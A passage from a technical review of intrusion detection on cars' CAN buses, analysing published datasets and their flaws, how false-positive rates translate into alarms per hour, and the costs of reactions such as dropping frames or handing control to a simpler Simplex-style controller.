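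That score is what a detector would get if it never raised an alarm. BIRCH's listed recall always equals its accuracy, which suggests that its scores are averages over normal and attack frames, weighted by the number of each. Take the test set with a known vehicle and known attacks, and suppose that 98.89% of its frames are normal. A silent detector would then score:

accuracy = weighted recall = 98.89%

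weighted precision = 0.9889 × 0.9889 + 0.0111 × 0 = 97.79%

weighted F1 = 98.34%

BIRCH's listed figures match those of a detector that never raises an alarm, both on this test set and on the other three. Another listed model has an accuracy of 1.11% on this test set, which is what a detector that always raises an alarm would get.

Lampe and Meng averaged the F1 scores of all their models and got 45.8% for unknown attacks on a known vehicle and 42.1% for known attacks on an unknown vehicle. They suggest that unfamiliar cars may disrupt detectors more than unfamiliar attacks do. The averages mix weighted scores with ordinary ones, so they only weakly support that conclusion.

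Researchers who use the collection don't always run its harder tests. *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT for Robust Controller-Area-Network Intrusion Detection* (Frenken, Bhatti and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of 80 to 95% on the collection's four parts, but only for known attacks on known vehicles. The collection also has no true masquerade attacks, which Lampe and Meng list as future work.

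### Masquerade attacks

The most recent results on masquerade attacks look much better than the figures for CANet and CANShield, but the best of them depend on attack labels. In *Phantom of the Masquerade*, Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed (2026) turned each window of 50 to 400 frames from ROAD into a graph. Each node is an identifier and carries the averages and spreads of the signals sent under it, and the links show which identifier follows which. They trained a neural network to tell attack graphs from normal ones, using the first 70% of each stretch of a recording, including the attack itself. They tested it on the remaining 30%, so the network had already learned from the same attack on the same car.

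*ATHENA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is closer to detection trained only on normal data. Its system learns from attack-free traffic how the data under each identifier usually changes from one frame to the next, and which changes under different identifiers occur together. It turns these patterns into rules and raises an alarm when a change doesn't fit them.

The table compares the two on the same attacks. The measures differ, so only the order within each column is informative.

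| Masquerade attack in ROAD | True frames per second | AUC, Ameen and colleagues (trained on attacks) | Recall, Wang and colleagues (rules from normal traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four false wheel speeds | 100 | 0.999 | 95.6% |
| Speedometer at its maximum | 100 | 0.988 | 92.3% |
| Reverse light forced on or off | 100 | 0.888 (on), 0.913 (off) | 77.1% |
| Coolant temperature at its maximum | 10 | 0.831 | 82.5% |

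Both systems do best when the attacker makes a large change to a frequent message. The reverse-light attacks change only one bit, and the coolant attack makes a large change to a message that the car sends only ten times a second. With windows of 50 frames, or about 21 milliseconds, Ameen and colleagues found that 78% of the windows during the coolant attack contained no false frame, so no detector could flag them on their contents alone. Windows of 400 frames avoid this problem because each contains at least one false frame.

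The AUC of 0.831 also makes the detector look better than it is. Only 5.4% of the windows in the coolant test belonged to the attack, and the average precision was 21.8%, compared with 5.4% for random guessing. Most alarms would therefore be false at many useful threshold settings.

The figures in *ATHENA* also warrant some caution. The listed F1 scores don't follow from the precision and recall. For the false wheel speeds, a precision of 99.96% and a recall of 95.63% would give an F1 score of about 97.8%, but the paper lists 91.66%. Averaging over several recordings could explain the difference. Averaging over attack and normal cases could also explain it, but then 95.63% would not be the share of attacks caught. Wang and colleagues also chose some settings based on their results on ROAD, although the ones they describe belong to the part of the system that checks timing. These results don't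 appear to include a test of the rules on a second car.

Other detectors that don't learn from attack examples did worse on ROAD. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, CANet averaged an AUC of 0.51 across the dataset's attacks, which is close to guessing and agrees with Koltai and colleagues' poor results. Ameen and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.75 for an unsupervised graph method by Jiang and colleagues.

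Even these results may be too favourable. Most of ROAD's masquerade attacks force a signal to an extreme value, and Ameen and colleagues warn that testing on them may overstate performance against an attacker who sends plausible values. The CrySyS dataset has subtler attacks, which replay earlier values or add a growing offset to the true ones. On these, CANet and CANShield had balanced accuracies of only 66% and 59%, even with thresholds chosen on the test data.

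### Faults in the public recordings

Some of the highest scores in the field come from recordings with serious faults. Car-Hacking appears to be the most widely used dataset, and two of the five detectors in the cross-dataset study had their best results on it. Its normal training traffic comes from a moving car, but when Verma and colleagues decoded the signals in the attack recordings, they found that nobody was driving the car during the attacks.

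This can make a detector trained on driving look better than it is. Traffic from a parked car differs from the training data even without an attack, so the detector may raise an alarm simply because the car is parked. Every such alarm counts as a correct detection if researchers take their normal test cases from the driving recordings, but taking them from the pauses between attacks adds false alarms instead. The recordings also end with long gaps without messages, about 22 seconds in one file and around 3,000 seconds in the others, probably because the car went into standby.

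A related dataset, usually called Survival Analysis, covers a Hyundai Sonata, a Kia Soul and a Chevrolet Spark. Verma and colleagues judge that a very simple timing detector could catch all its attacks, because the attackers inject frames at such a high rate. The dataset has only 60 to 90 seconds of normal traffic per car, which they consider too little for robust training, let alone for measuring false alarms. Khandelwal and Shreejith's autoencoder was tested on the same three attack types in two of these car models, so its recall of 94 to 100% probably reflects how conspicuous the attacks were.

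OTIDS, the Kia Soul dataset, includes an attack that its creators call impersonation. The journal version of *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data* (Verma et al., 2024) shows that the genuine unit often keeps answering alongside the attacker. The extra frames disturb the timing and make the attack easier to detect than a real masquerade, though some researchers treat it as one. Ameen and colleagues cite a detector with 99.92% accuracy on this attack, but that result is poor evidence that the detector could catch a real masquerade. OTIDS also lacks labels for individual attack frames, and its stated attack times seem to be wrong.

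Other faults make the results hard to interpret but don't clearly favour the detector. Most of the attacks in CIDv2 were added to finished recordings, with the timestamps adjusted by hand. On a real bus, an extra frame delays others according to their priority, and manual editing doesn't reproduce that. The dataset's flooding attack overwrites ten seconds of frames, which disturbs the traffic less than a real flood would.

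ROAD avoids many of these problems. Its creators attacked a car while driving it on a rolling road, checked the physical effects, and injected only one false frame after each true one. But to hide the car's identity, they replaced some irregular and very infrequent messages with a filler and removed diagnostic messages. The normal traffic in the dataset may therefore be more regular than the traffic a deployed detector would receive.

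Researchers can also introduce errors when they prepare or score the data. If overlapping windows land in both the training and the test set, a detector is partly tested on frames it was trained on. Ameen and colleagues found this problem in an earlier study of masquerade attacks, and split their own recordings before cutting them into windows. Lampe and Meng reset the dates in all their files so that a model couldn't learn to associate attacks with a particular day. Koltai and colleagues had planned to include a sixth method, but found that its widely cited results were calculated with true positives and true negatives swapped. Its developers confirmed the error, and the corrected scores were substantially different.

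### Does combining detectors close the gaps?

A car could run several detectors at once, such as a timing rule to catch injected frames and a signal-based detector to look for masquerades. Koltai and colleagues recommend this kind of combination but did not test one.

If a car ran all three raw-frame detectors and always used the best one for each attack family, it would score 94.2% for flooding and 90.4% for injection under a chosen identifier, but only 50.7% for replay and 13.5% for suspension. These scores are a rough guide rather than a strict upper limit. Combining the detectors might make use of weak evidence that several of them share, and a simple timer for overdue messages might catch many of the suspensions.

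*ATHENA* provides more direct evidence that adding a detector that examines data can catch attacks that timing checks miss, at least on the one car tested. It combines timing rules with data rules, and the data rules account for its results on masquerades. When Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary neural network without the rest of the framework, it caught 0.05% of the wheel-speed masquerade and 4.6% of the reverse-light one. The full system's recall was 95.6% and 77.1%, respectively.

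Frenken and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained one network only on normal traffic and another on labelled attacks, then added their scores, weighting the first at 15% and the second at 85%. Across six test sets, the mean F1 score was 0.926 for the combination and 0.927 for the second network alone. But they tested only on known attacks, which the second network already detected well. They didn't test whether the first network would help with unseen attacks, which is the main reason to include it.

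Combining detectors also affects false alarms. If two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, a car that responds to either one has a rate of 1.99%. Requiring both to agree would cut the rate to 0.01%, but the car would then ignore every attack that only one of them can detect. Pairing a timing detector with a signal-based one would then no longer help catch a well-made masquerade, which triggers only the signal-based detector.

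Combining detectors does not help with attacks that none of them can detect, such as a masquerade with plausible values that no detector checks against a related signal.

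## How many false alarms does a low false-positive rate produce?

A detector on a busy CAN bus may make thousands of decisions a minute, so a false-positive rate well below 1% can still mean hundreds of false alarms an hour. Attacks are also rare, so nearly all the alarms on the road may be false. Published scores can hide both problems because test recordings contain far more attacks than occur in normal driving.

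### From a rate to alarms per hour

The expected number of false alarms depends on how many normal cases the detector judges:

false alarms per hour = false-positive rate × normal cases per hour

On a bus with 2,000 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives very different totals for different kinds of case:

| What the detector judges | Cases per hour | False alarms per hour at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
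| Single frames | 7,200,000 | 7,200 |
| Blocks of 100 frames | 72,000 | 72 |
| One-second windows | 3,600 | 3.6 |

Longer windows don't necessarily reduce false alarms. A window gives a detector more chances to find something odd, so its false-positive rate per window is often higher than its rate per frame. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) gives an example from outside network security, using a model that predicts when drivers will take back control of their cars. At one alarm setting, the model had a false-alarm rate of 5.3% per short interval and 10.0% per window, though neither figure is a rate per hour of driving.

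Meyer, Häckel and colleagues (2021), in *Network Anomaly Detection in Cars*, consider a single message that a control unit sends every 100 milliseconds, or 36,000 times an hour. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the detector raises a false alarm every 2.8 hours on average. At the same rate on all 2,000 frames a second, it would raise 72 false alarms an hour.

### The chance that an alarm is real

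How far a driver or a carmaker can trust an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. People tend to overlook this when they judge a test by its accuracy, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to computer security using Bayes' theorem. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the share of all cases that are attacks, then

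chance that an alarm is real = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of cases that are attacks and raise an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of cases that are normal and raise an alarm.

Take a detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and suppose that one window in a million contains an attack. In a million windows, the detector raises 0.99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones on average:

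0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.00099999…) ≈ 0.00099

About one alarm in a thousand is real. A million one-second windows is 278 hours of driving, or about nine months for a car driven an hour a day. The table shows results for other false-positive rates if recall stays at 99%.

| False-positive rate per window | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 an hour | 1 in 10,000 |
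| 0.1% | 3.6 an hour | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 every 2.8 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 1 every 28 hours | 1 in 11 |
| 0.0001% | 1 every 278 hours | 1 in 2 |

Improving recall helps much less than lowering the false-positive rate. Raising recall from 50% to 100% can at most double the share of alarms that are real, while published false-positive rates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

Axelsson's own example is a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms are real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion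 Detection* (1999), Axelsson estimates that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 per event, and doubts that this is attainable. The network is also an easier setting than a car, because its attacks are 20 times as common as in the one-in-a-million example.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that there still seems to be no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

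The rate of one attacked window in a million is an assumption, and the true rate for cars could be much lower. If nobody ever attacks a car, all its alarms are false, whatever the detector's recall. A window without an alarm nearly always contains no attack, but attacks are so rare that this would be just as true without a detector.

### A published count, corrected

Blevins and colleagues calculated that their best detector, the binning rule for message timing, produced 1,821 alerts a minute. It had 98.6% precision and 99.2% recall on test recordings that lasted about 12.3 minutes and held 1,588,263 messages, 61,516 of them attacks. To get the alert rate, they applied the 1.4% by which precision fell short of 100% to all 1.6 million messages.

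That figure is too high. The 1.4% is a share of the alarms, not of all the messages. The published figures imply the following:

correct alarms = 0.992 × 61,516 ≈ 61,024

all alarms = 61,024 / 0.986 ≈ 61,890

false alarms = 61,890 − 61,024 ≈ 866

false alarms per minute = 866 / 12.3 ≈ 70

false-positive rate per message = 866 / (1,588,263 − 61,516) ≈ 0.06%

The team concluded from its count that the results were insufficient in practice. The corrected count supports the same conclusion, since seventy false alarms a minute is more than one a second.

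Such differences barely change the F1 score. Another detector in the study raises an alarm if at least three of the last six gaps between messages are unusually short. Its F1 score was 98.6%, against 99.0% for binning. By the same calculation, it produces about 1,507 false alarms, or 122 a minute, 74% more than binning.

The high precision also depends on how common attacks were in the recordings, where they made up 3.9% of the messages. If one message in a million were an attack and the two error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 570 would be real.

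Even the 0.06% rate may not hold for ordinary driving. It may be too low, because Blevins and colleagues tuned the threshold on these same labelled attacks. It may also be too high, because injected frames shorten the gaps around genuine ones, which could cause false alarms that would not occur without an attack. The recordings come from the ROAD dataset, which also contains about 71 minutes of normal driving on the road. Blevins and colleagues did not use this data for training or testing, so they could have used it to count false alarms directly.

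### What a clean calibration set can establish

Khandelwal and Shreejith avoided one of these problems by setting the threshold of their autoencoder for identifier sequences without attack data. In the final test, the autoencoder flagged 27 of 1,504 normal blocks from the Chevrolet Spark, or 1.8%. At 2,000 frames a second, a car produces 72,000 blocks of 100 frames an hour, so this rate would mean about 1,300 false alarms an hour, or one every three seconds.

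The detector flagged none of the 1,785 normal blocks from the Hyundai Sonata. That doesn't mean its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were f and the blocks were independent, the chance of no false alarm in 1,785 blocks would be

(1 − f)¹⁷⁸⁵

This equals 5% when f is about 0.17%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour.

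The 1,785 blocks contain less information than the independence assumption implies, because neighbouring blocks come from the same few moments of driving and tend to resemble each other. At 2,000 frames a second, they cover only 89 seconds of traffic. All the normal blocks in this test also come from attack recordings, in which the attackers injected frames for five seconds at a time, so their false-positive rate may differ from that of a car that has not been attacked. For the Spark, the rate varied between recordings, from 0.6% in the fuzzing file to 2.9% in the malfunction file.

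The size of the calibration set could explain much of the Spark's rate. Khandelwal and Shreejith's threshold is in effect the highest score among their 150 normal calibration blocks, and a general rule gives a rough idea of the rate to expect from such a threshold.

Suppose that a developer has finished training the detector and then computes the scores s₁ to sₙ of n normal blocks that it has never processed. The threshold is the highest of these scores. A new normal block raises a false alarm only if its score, sₙ₊₁, is higher than all of them. If the new block comes from the same source as the others, and their order carries no information, each of the n + 1 blocks is equally likely to have the highest score. Therefore

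chance of a false alarm = P(sₙ₊₁ > highest of s₁ … sₙ) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

The chance of a false alarm is smaller than 1/(n + 1) if several blocks can tie for the highest score, as can happen when the score counts wrong digits. For 150 blocks, the limit is 1/151, or 0.66%, which would allow up to about 480 false alarms an hour.

This limit is an average over all possible calibration sets. A particular set may happen to contain only unremarkable blocks, which makes the threshold too low. If the blocks are independent, the chance that more than a share x of all normal blocks lies above the threshold is at most (1 − x)ⁿ. For x = 2% and n = 150, that is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. So with 150 clean blocks, the developer can't rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 2%. Even if the traffic hadn't changed, a rate at least as high as the Spark's 1.8% would occur in up to about one calibration in 15.

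A threshold set at the highest calibration score gives, on average, at most about one false alarm in a drive as long as the calibration recording. The 150 blocks cover 7.5 seconds at 2,000 frames a second, so for them the limit is about one false alarm every 7.5 seconds. To expect no more than one in 100 hours, a developer would need 100 hours of normal traffic for calibration alone. Setting the threshold above the highest score would reduce false alarms further, but the developer couldn't tell from the normal recordings by how much, or how many attacks the detector would then miss.

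All of this assumes that future normal traffic resembles the calibration traffic. Tomlinson (2020), in *Detecting Cyber Attacks on the Automotive Controller Area Network*, tested that assumption with a one-class support vector machine on accelerator-related signals. He set ν, the target share of normal records left outside the detector's boundary, to 1.5%. On 1,000 normal records from the journey that supplied the training data, the detector raised 17 false alarms (1.7%), close to the target. On 1,000 normal records from another journey in the same car, a few days apart, it raised 524 (52.4%).

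Adding a second journey to the training data didn't help, as the detector then raised 538 false alarms on the other journey. Training on samples from an 82-minute drive instead reduced that number to 157, but raised the number on the first journey from 17 to 184. A similar detector for speed-related signals was much less affected by the change of journey, with 14 false alarms on the first and 34 on the other. These results show that a detector can meet its target on one journey and flag half of the normal traffic on another, but they come from one car and a handful of drives, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

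### False alarms over longer drives

The most direct way to measure false alarms per hour is to drive normally for many hours and count them. Few such counts seem to be public. Tomlinson's tests of timing detectors come fairly close, because they use 30-minute drives in two cars, through town traffic and on faster roads. He added brief simulated attacks to the recordings, 20 for each identifier, and divided each identifier's traffic into two-second windows.

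He compared three rules. The first raises an alarm if a gap between messages differs from the window's average by more than a fixed limit. The second, the Z-score rule, measures that difference relative to how much the gaps in the window normally vary. The third predicts each gap with ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. The table shows the results for injected messages when the rules monitored all identifiers.

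| Rule | False alarms, car A | Attacks missed, car A | False alarms, car B | Attacks missed, car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 5,404 | 0 of 1,040 | 239 | 0 of 560 |
| ARIMA | 101 | 811 of 1,040 | 314 | 265 of 560 |
| Z-score | 16 | 856 of 1,040 | 56 | 290 of 560 |

The drives lasted half an hour, so the hourly rates are twice as high. Even the best result, from the Z-score rule on car A, was 32 false alarms an hour, and that rule missed 82% of the attacks. Tomlinson also chose the limits using labelled attacks.

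Tomlinson first tested the fixed limit on the five identifiers with the highest priority, where it caught every attack in both cars without a false alarm. It produced the 5,404 false alarms on car A only when he extended it to all identifiers, including some with much less regular timing. He suggests that a separate limit for each identifier might remove many of these false alarms, but he didn't test this.

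Häckel, Meyer and colleagues (2023) report a longer trial in *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles*. They rebuilt a Seat Ateca so that its CAN messages travelled between parts of the car over Ethernet, and installed detectors that learned the normal behaviour of individual data streams. One detector raised no false alarms in eight hours of regular operation, but if false alarms occur at random, its true rate could still be about one every 2.7 hours. Across the whole system, false alarms remained too frequent for the car to react to alarms automatically.

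Several of the same researchers had earlier avoided false alarms altogether in a simulation. The system Meyer and colleagues describe enforces the timing, size and bandwidth limits that the car's designers specified for each stream on an Ethernet network, rather than learning limits from recordings. It counts anything outside the specification as an anomaly. If the specification is correct and covers even rare situations such as a crash, normal traffic never breaks it. But the system can't detect false data that stays within the specification, and it needs design documents that outside researchers rarely have for a CAN bus.

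Public recordings are too short to establish a very low false-alarm rate. ROAD has about three hours of normal traffic, and the CrySyS dataset has just over two and a half, according to Koltai and colleagues. A detector that averages one false alarm an hour would run through all three hours of ROAD without any about 5% of the time, so a run with no false alarms couldn't exclude that rate. In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because developers need part of the recordings for training.

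### Merging repeated alarms

The hourly totals above count every alarm separately, but a car could treat several alarms in quick succession as one event. This would lower the totals more if the false alarms are clustered than if they are spread out evenly.

False alarms are likely to cluster. Many detectors keep recent traffic in memory, so one odd message can affect several decisions in a row. In CANet, for instance, a single large error keeps the alarm on until that signal's next message arrives. A steep hill or snowy road missing from the training data may also produce odd readings for minutes. In Tomlinson's test, false alarms were concentrated on identifiers with irregular timing.

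Suppose a car merges all alarms within a minute of the first into one event. If the Spark's 1,300 false alarms an hour came at random moments, a new event would start on average about three seconds after the previous one ended. The car would record 57 events an hour, and an event would be in progress 96% of the time. A real attack would almost always begin during one of these events, so it wouldn't be recorded as a separate event. If the same 1,300 alarms came in 20 short bursts, merging would leave 20 events and at least 40 minutes an hour without an alarm. Khandelwal and Shreejith give only the totals for each recording, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

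A detector can also wait for repeated evidence before raising an alarm. Three of the four timing detectors that Blevins and colleagues compared do this, assuming that an attacker must keep injecting messages to have a physical effect. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the gaps between normal messages and these errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million. But the errors cluster, which makes such runs far more common. Waiting also delays the alarm and misses attacks that need only one or two false messages.

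Merging alarms into events reduces the number of correct alarms too, often by more than the number of false ones. Häckel and colleagues flooded their car's network for 134 seconds while a detector assessed the traffic every 0.1 seconds, so it could report the same attack 1,340 times. In the test by Blevins and colleagues, the 61,024 correct alarms came from 16 recordings. If each recording counts as one attack and the detector caught all of them, there are 16 correct events. At least half of all events would then be real only if the 866 false alarms merged into 16 or fewer separate events, not counting any that occurred during an attack and merged with the correct alarms. A precision of 98.6% per message may therefore correspond to a much lower precision per event.

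## What does a false alarm cost when the system acts on it?

The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on how the system responds. A false alarm takes up a little storage if the car only logs the event, but it could cause a crash if the car brakes hard on a motorway. A detector that is accurate enough to trigger logging may therefore be far too unreliable to trigger braking.

### Six reactions, from cheap to costly

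The table lists common reactions roughly in order of what a needless one costs.

| Reaction | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a missed attack or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Uses storage and an investigator's time | Investigators have no record of it |
| Report it to the maker | Adds to the analysts' workload | The maker may not learn that someone is attacking its cars |
| Warn the driver | Distracts the driver and weakens trust in later warnings | The driver has no reason to slow down or take over |
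| Drop the frame | Removes a genuine message, perhaps a brake command | The false frame reaches units that may act on it |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The car slows down or loses a function | The failing controller stays in charge |
| Stop the vehicle | Blocks traffic and may cause a rear-end collision | The vehicle drives on in a dangerous state |

Logging and reporting don't stop an attack in progress, so correct alarms are also less useful when the system only logs or reports them. They mainly help the carmaker protect cars later.

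A false-alarm rate that one driver would hardly notice can still overwhelm the carmaker's analysts. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 one-second windows, or about once every 28 hours of driving. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would send 36,000 false reports daily.

False warnings reduce the driver's trust. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, name lost trust and unnecessary countermeasures as the main harms of excessive false alarms. An attacker can also provoke false alarms deliberately to trigger a harmful automatic reaction. Even a correct warning may not help much, because it doesn't show the driver what is wrong.

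Dropping a frame is the first reaction in the table that directly changes how the car behaves. A control unit can drop another unit's frame by sending an error signal during transmission, which makes the receivers discard the frame. Khandelwal and Shreejith describe an earlier system that does this with an anomaly-detection algorithm called iForest. They warn that at higher false-positive rates the system could drop many messages and cause "a partial or total loss of critical functionality".

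The bus's error handling could make this worse, because it disconnects a unit after too many failed transmissions. Each failure adds 8 to the unit's error counter, but each success subtracts only 1. If a detector spoiled more than one in nine of a healthy unit's transmissions, the counter would rise on average and the bus would eventually disconnect the unit. The unit also resends a spoiled frame automatically, so a detector that flagged the frame because of its contents would probably flag every repeat until the unit was disconnected.

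A detector that drops too many frames might cause control units to revert to fail-safe settings. Lampe and Meng note that units do this when a flood of messages prevents them from communicating. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek attacked had a similar built-in reaction, which turned off collision prevention. This blocked one route for the attackers, but a false alarm that triggered it would have disabled a safety function.

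Some cars on the road already cut off suspicious senders. Lampe and Meng found that a 2016 Chevrolet Silverado disconnected them from the bus if they sent too many spoofed frames too quickly, while a 2011 Chevrolet Impala rarely did. They also explain that if a masquerade or replay attack gets through, the receiving units could start dangerous or even destructive actions.

Detectors that score whole windows can't drop single frames. They could still trigger a stop or a switch to another controller, but false alarms do the most harm when they trigger those reactions.

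### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

Decision theory offers a standard rule for when to react. Let p be the probability that the case at hand is an attack, given its anomaly score. Let F be the cost of reacting to a normal case and M the cost of leaving an attack alone. Reacting costs (1 − p) × F on average, and doing nothing costs p × M. Reacting is therefore cheaper if

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a needless reaction, the system should react once the probability of an attack exceeds 1%. This threshold assumes that the reaction prevents all the damage from a real attack and does no harm of its own in that case.

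Developers rarely know p for a single score, but they can compare thresholds by their total cost. With N cases, a share b of attacks, recall r and false-positive rate f, this is

expected cost = N × (b × (1 − r) × M + (1 − b) × f × F)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A car drives for a million one-second windows, or about 278 hours, and one window contains an attack. Missing the attack causes a loss of 100,000 units. At a loose threshold, the detector has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gives about 1,000 false alarms. At a strict threshold, it has 70% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, which gives about 10 false alarms. If each needless reaction causes a loss of 100 units, the expected loss at the loose threshold is 0.05 × 100,000 + 1,000 × 100 = 105,000 units.

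| Cost of one needless reaction | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | No automatic reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slow down briefly) | 6,000 | 30,010 | 100,000 |
| 100 (switch to a simpler controller) | 105,000 | 31,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 (stop in traffic) | 10,005,000 | 130,000 | 100,000 |

The loose threshold does the least harm if the car only slows down briefly, and the strict one does the least harm if the car switches controllers. If the car can only react by stopping in traffic, it does better without the detector. The same detector could therefore use two thresholds, a loose one for mild reactions and a strict one for drastic reactions.

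The result also depends on how common attacks are. If only one window in 100 million contained an attack, the expected loss over the same 278 hours would be 1,000 units without a detector. Switching controllers at the strict threshold would raise it to 1,300 units, 1,000 of them from false alarms, so it would be better not to react.

A developer with only normal data can estimate f, but not b or r. The developer can set a tolerable number of false alarms and accept the resulting recall. This is a reasonable way to limit the known harm from false alarms, but it doesn't show that the detector is worth having.

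### Handing control to a simpler controller

A natural response to an alarm is to switch from the learned controller to a simpler one. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and the best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) traces Simplex to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on safely upgrading control software while a system is running.

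A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. It works as follows:

1. Engineers define the safe states, such as those in which a car is not touching an obstacle.
2. They work out from which of these states the simple controller can still keep the system safe. These are the recoverable states.
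3. While the system runs, the decision module checks how close it is to leaving the recoverable states.
4. Before it leaves them, the module hands control to the simple controller.

The engineers verify the simple controller and the switching rule, which are both small enough to analyse, and never have to verify the neural network.

The switch must come early enough to allow for delay. Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, with a simple controller that brakes at a constant deceleration a. The module must switch at the latest when the distance to the obstacle is

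switching distance = v² / (2a) + v × delay

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car decelerating at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises the switching distance to 42 metres, and a delay of one second raises it to 60. A slow monitor therefore has to intervene farther from an obstacle, which leads to more needless interventions. With the one-second delay, the car would brake for an obstacle 50 metres away even if the learned controller was about to steer around it.

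The time needed to collect data is part of this delay. Al-Eryani notes that a monitor that estimates the state from a window of L samples gives only the state as it was L − 1 steps earlier. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) treats the interval between checks similarly, using a car that must keep a safe distance. In the car's safest state, the monitor can be wrong about the risk for two cycles in a row before the car breaks the distance rule. The limit is one cycle in the next state and zero in the riskiest. A monitor that checks too rarely may miss a change of state and switch to the trusted controller too late. The interval must also suit every speed and acceleration the car may reach.

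How much a false alarm degrades performance depends on how long the simple controller stays in charge. In the traditional Simplex design, it never hands control back, so a single false alarm degrades performance for the rest of the run. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapted Simplex to neural controllers and added rules for returning control to the network.

A shorter hold can also be disruptive if false alarms are frequent. Kaczmarek, in *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, describes a supervisor for a lunar rover that normally halts the rover when it breaks a safety rule. To prevent rapid switching, the supervisor usually keeps the rover in the safe state for at least two seconds. Suppose a vehicle used the same two-second stop with a detector that raised 1,300 false alarms an hour at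 random moments, which is the rate Khandelwal and Shreejith's detector would produce on a Chevrolet Spark with 2,000 frames a second. Even if the vehicle ignored further alarms during each stop, it would be stopped about 42% of the time.

Kaczmarek's supervisor checks simple limits that engineers set in advance, rather than looking for anomalies. For example, it checks that the rover's speed is below 0.5 metres per second and that any predicted collision is more than two seconds away. The difference matters because the Simplex guarantee relies on switching before the system leaves the recoverable states, and an anomaly score measures how unusual an input is, not how close the car is to danger. Replacing the switching rule with an anomaly detector therefore gives up the guarantee unless someone can show that the score rises early enough before every dangerous state.

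The fallback also needs reliable inputs. If a camera-based steering network makes errors on a flooded road, a simple controller that uses the same camera may do no better. Stopping needs less information, but a car that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing isn't necessarily safe.

### How monitor errors add up to a risk of failure

The basic Simplex guarantee assumes that the decision module knows the system's true state. Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026) makes a more realistic assumption. According to Al-Eryani, it treats the monitor as a noisy sensor with measured miss and false-alarm rates and a known distribution of detection delays. Kaczmarek uses these to derive an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed period. Al-Eryani considers this the strongest existing form of the guarantee for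 an imperfect monitor.

A simple sum illustrates why all three quantities matter. It is not Kaczmarek's formula, but it adds up the main ways in which a monitored system can fail:

chance of failure ≤ h × (m + d + u) + a × q

Here h is the expected number of dangerous situations in the period, and a is the expected number of false alarms. For each dangerous situation, m is the chance that the monitor misses it, d is the chance that the alarm comes too late, and u is the chance that the fallback fails despite a timely alarm. For each false alarm, q is the chance that the needless fallback causes a failure.

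Suppose that a vehicle expects 0.1 dangerous situations in 100 hours, each of which would lead to a failure without a monitor. Let m be 5%, d 2% and u 1%, and let one needless fallback in 1,000 cause a failure. These numbers are again invented. With one false alarm every 28 hours, the limit is

0.1 × 0.08 + 3.6 × 0.001 ≈ 1.2%

Without the monitor, the risk of failure would be 10%. With one false alarm an hour, the risk from false alarms alone rises to 10%, and the total to 10.8%. The monitor still handles 92% of dangerous situations, but its false alarms could now cause more failures than it prevents.

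Such calculations need stable, measurable error rates. Al-Eryani argues that they work for random errors but not for an attacker who chooses what the monitor receives, because the attacker's choices follow no fixed rate. Kaczmarek's result therefore applies better to a learned controller in unfamiliar weather than to a detector that has to withstand attacks on the bus.

Measuring the miss rate also takes examples of failure. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) pairs a monitor with a controller that always keeps a fallback plan available, one that doesn't depend on the learned perception system. The monitor has to detect perception errors too large for the main controller to tolerate. With n calibration cases, the chance that it misses such an error is at most

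δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

The developer chooses the target δ. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the failures in operation differ from those in calibration, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If δ is 5%, TV is 0 and there are 99 calibration cases, the limit is 6%. But the calibration cases must be perception failures, so normal recordings alone can't provide this limit.

### Cases from the road

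Three cases show what these costs look like in practice. None of them involved an anomaly detector on the CAN bus.

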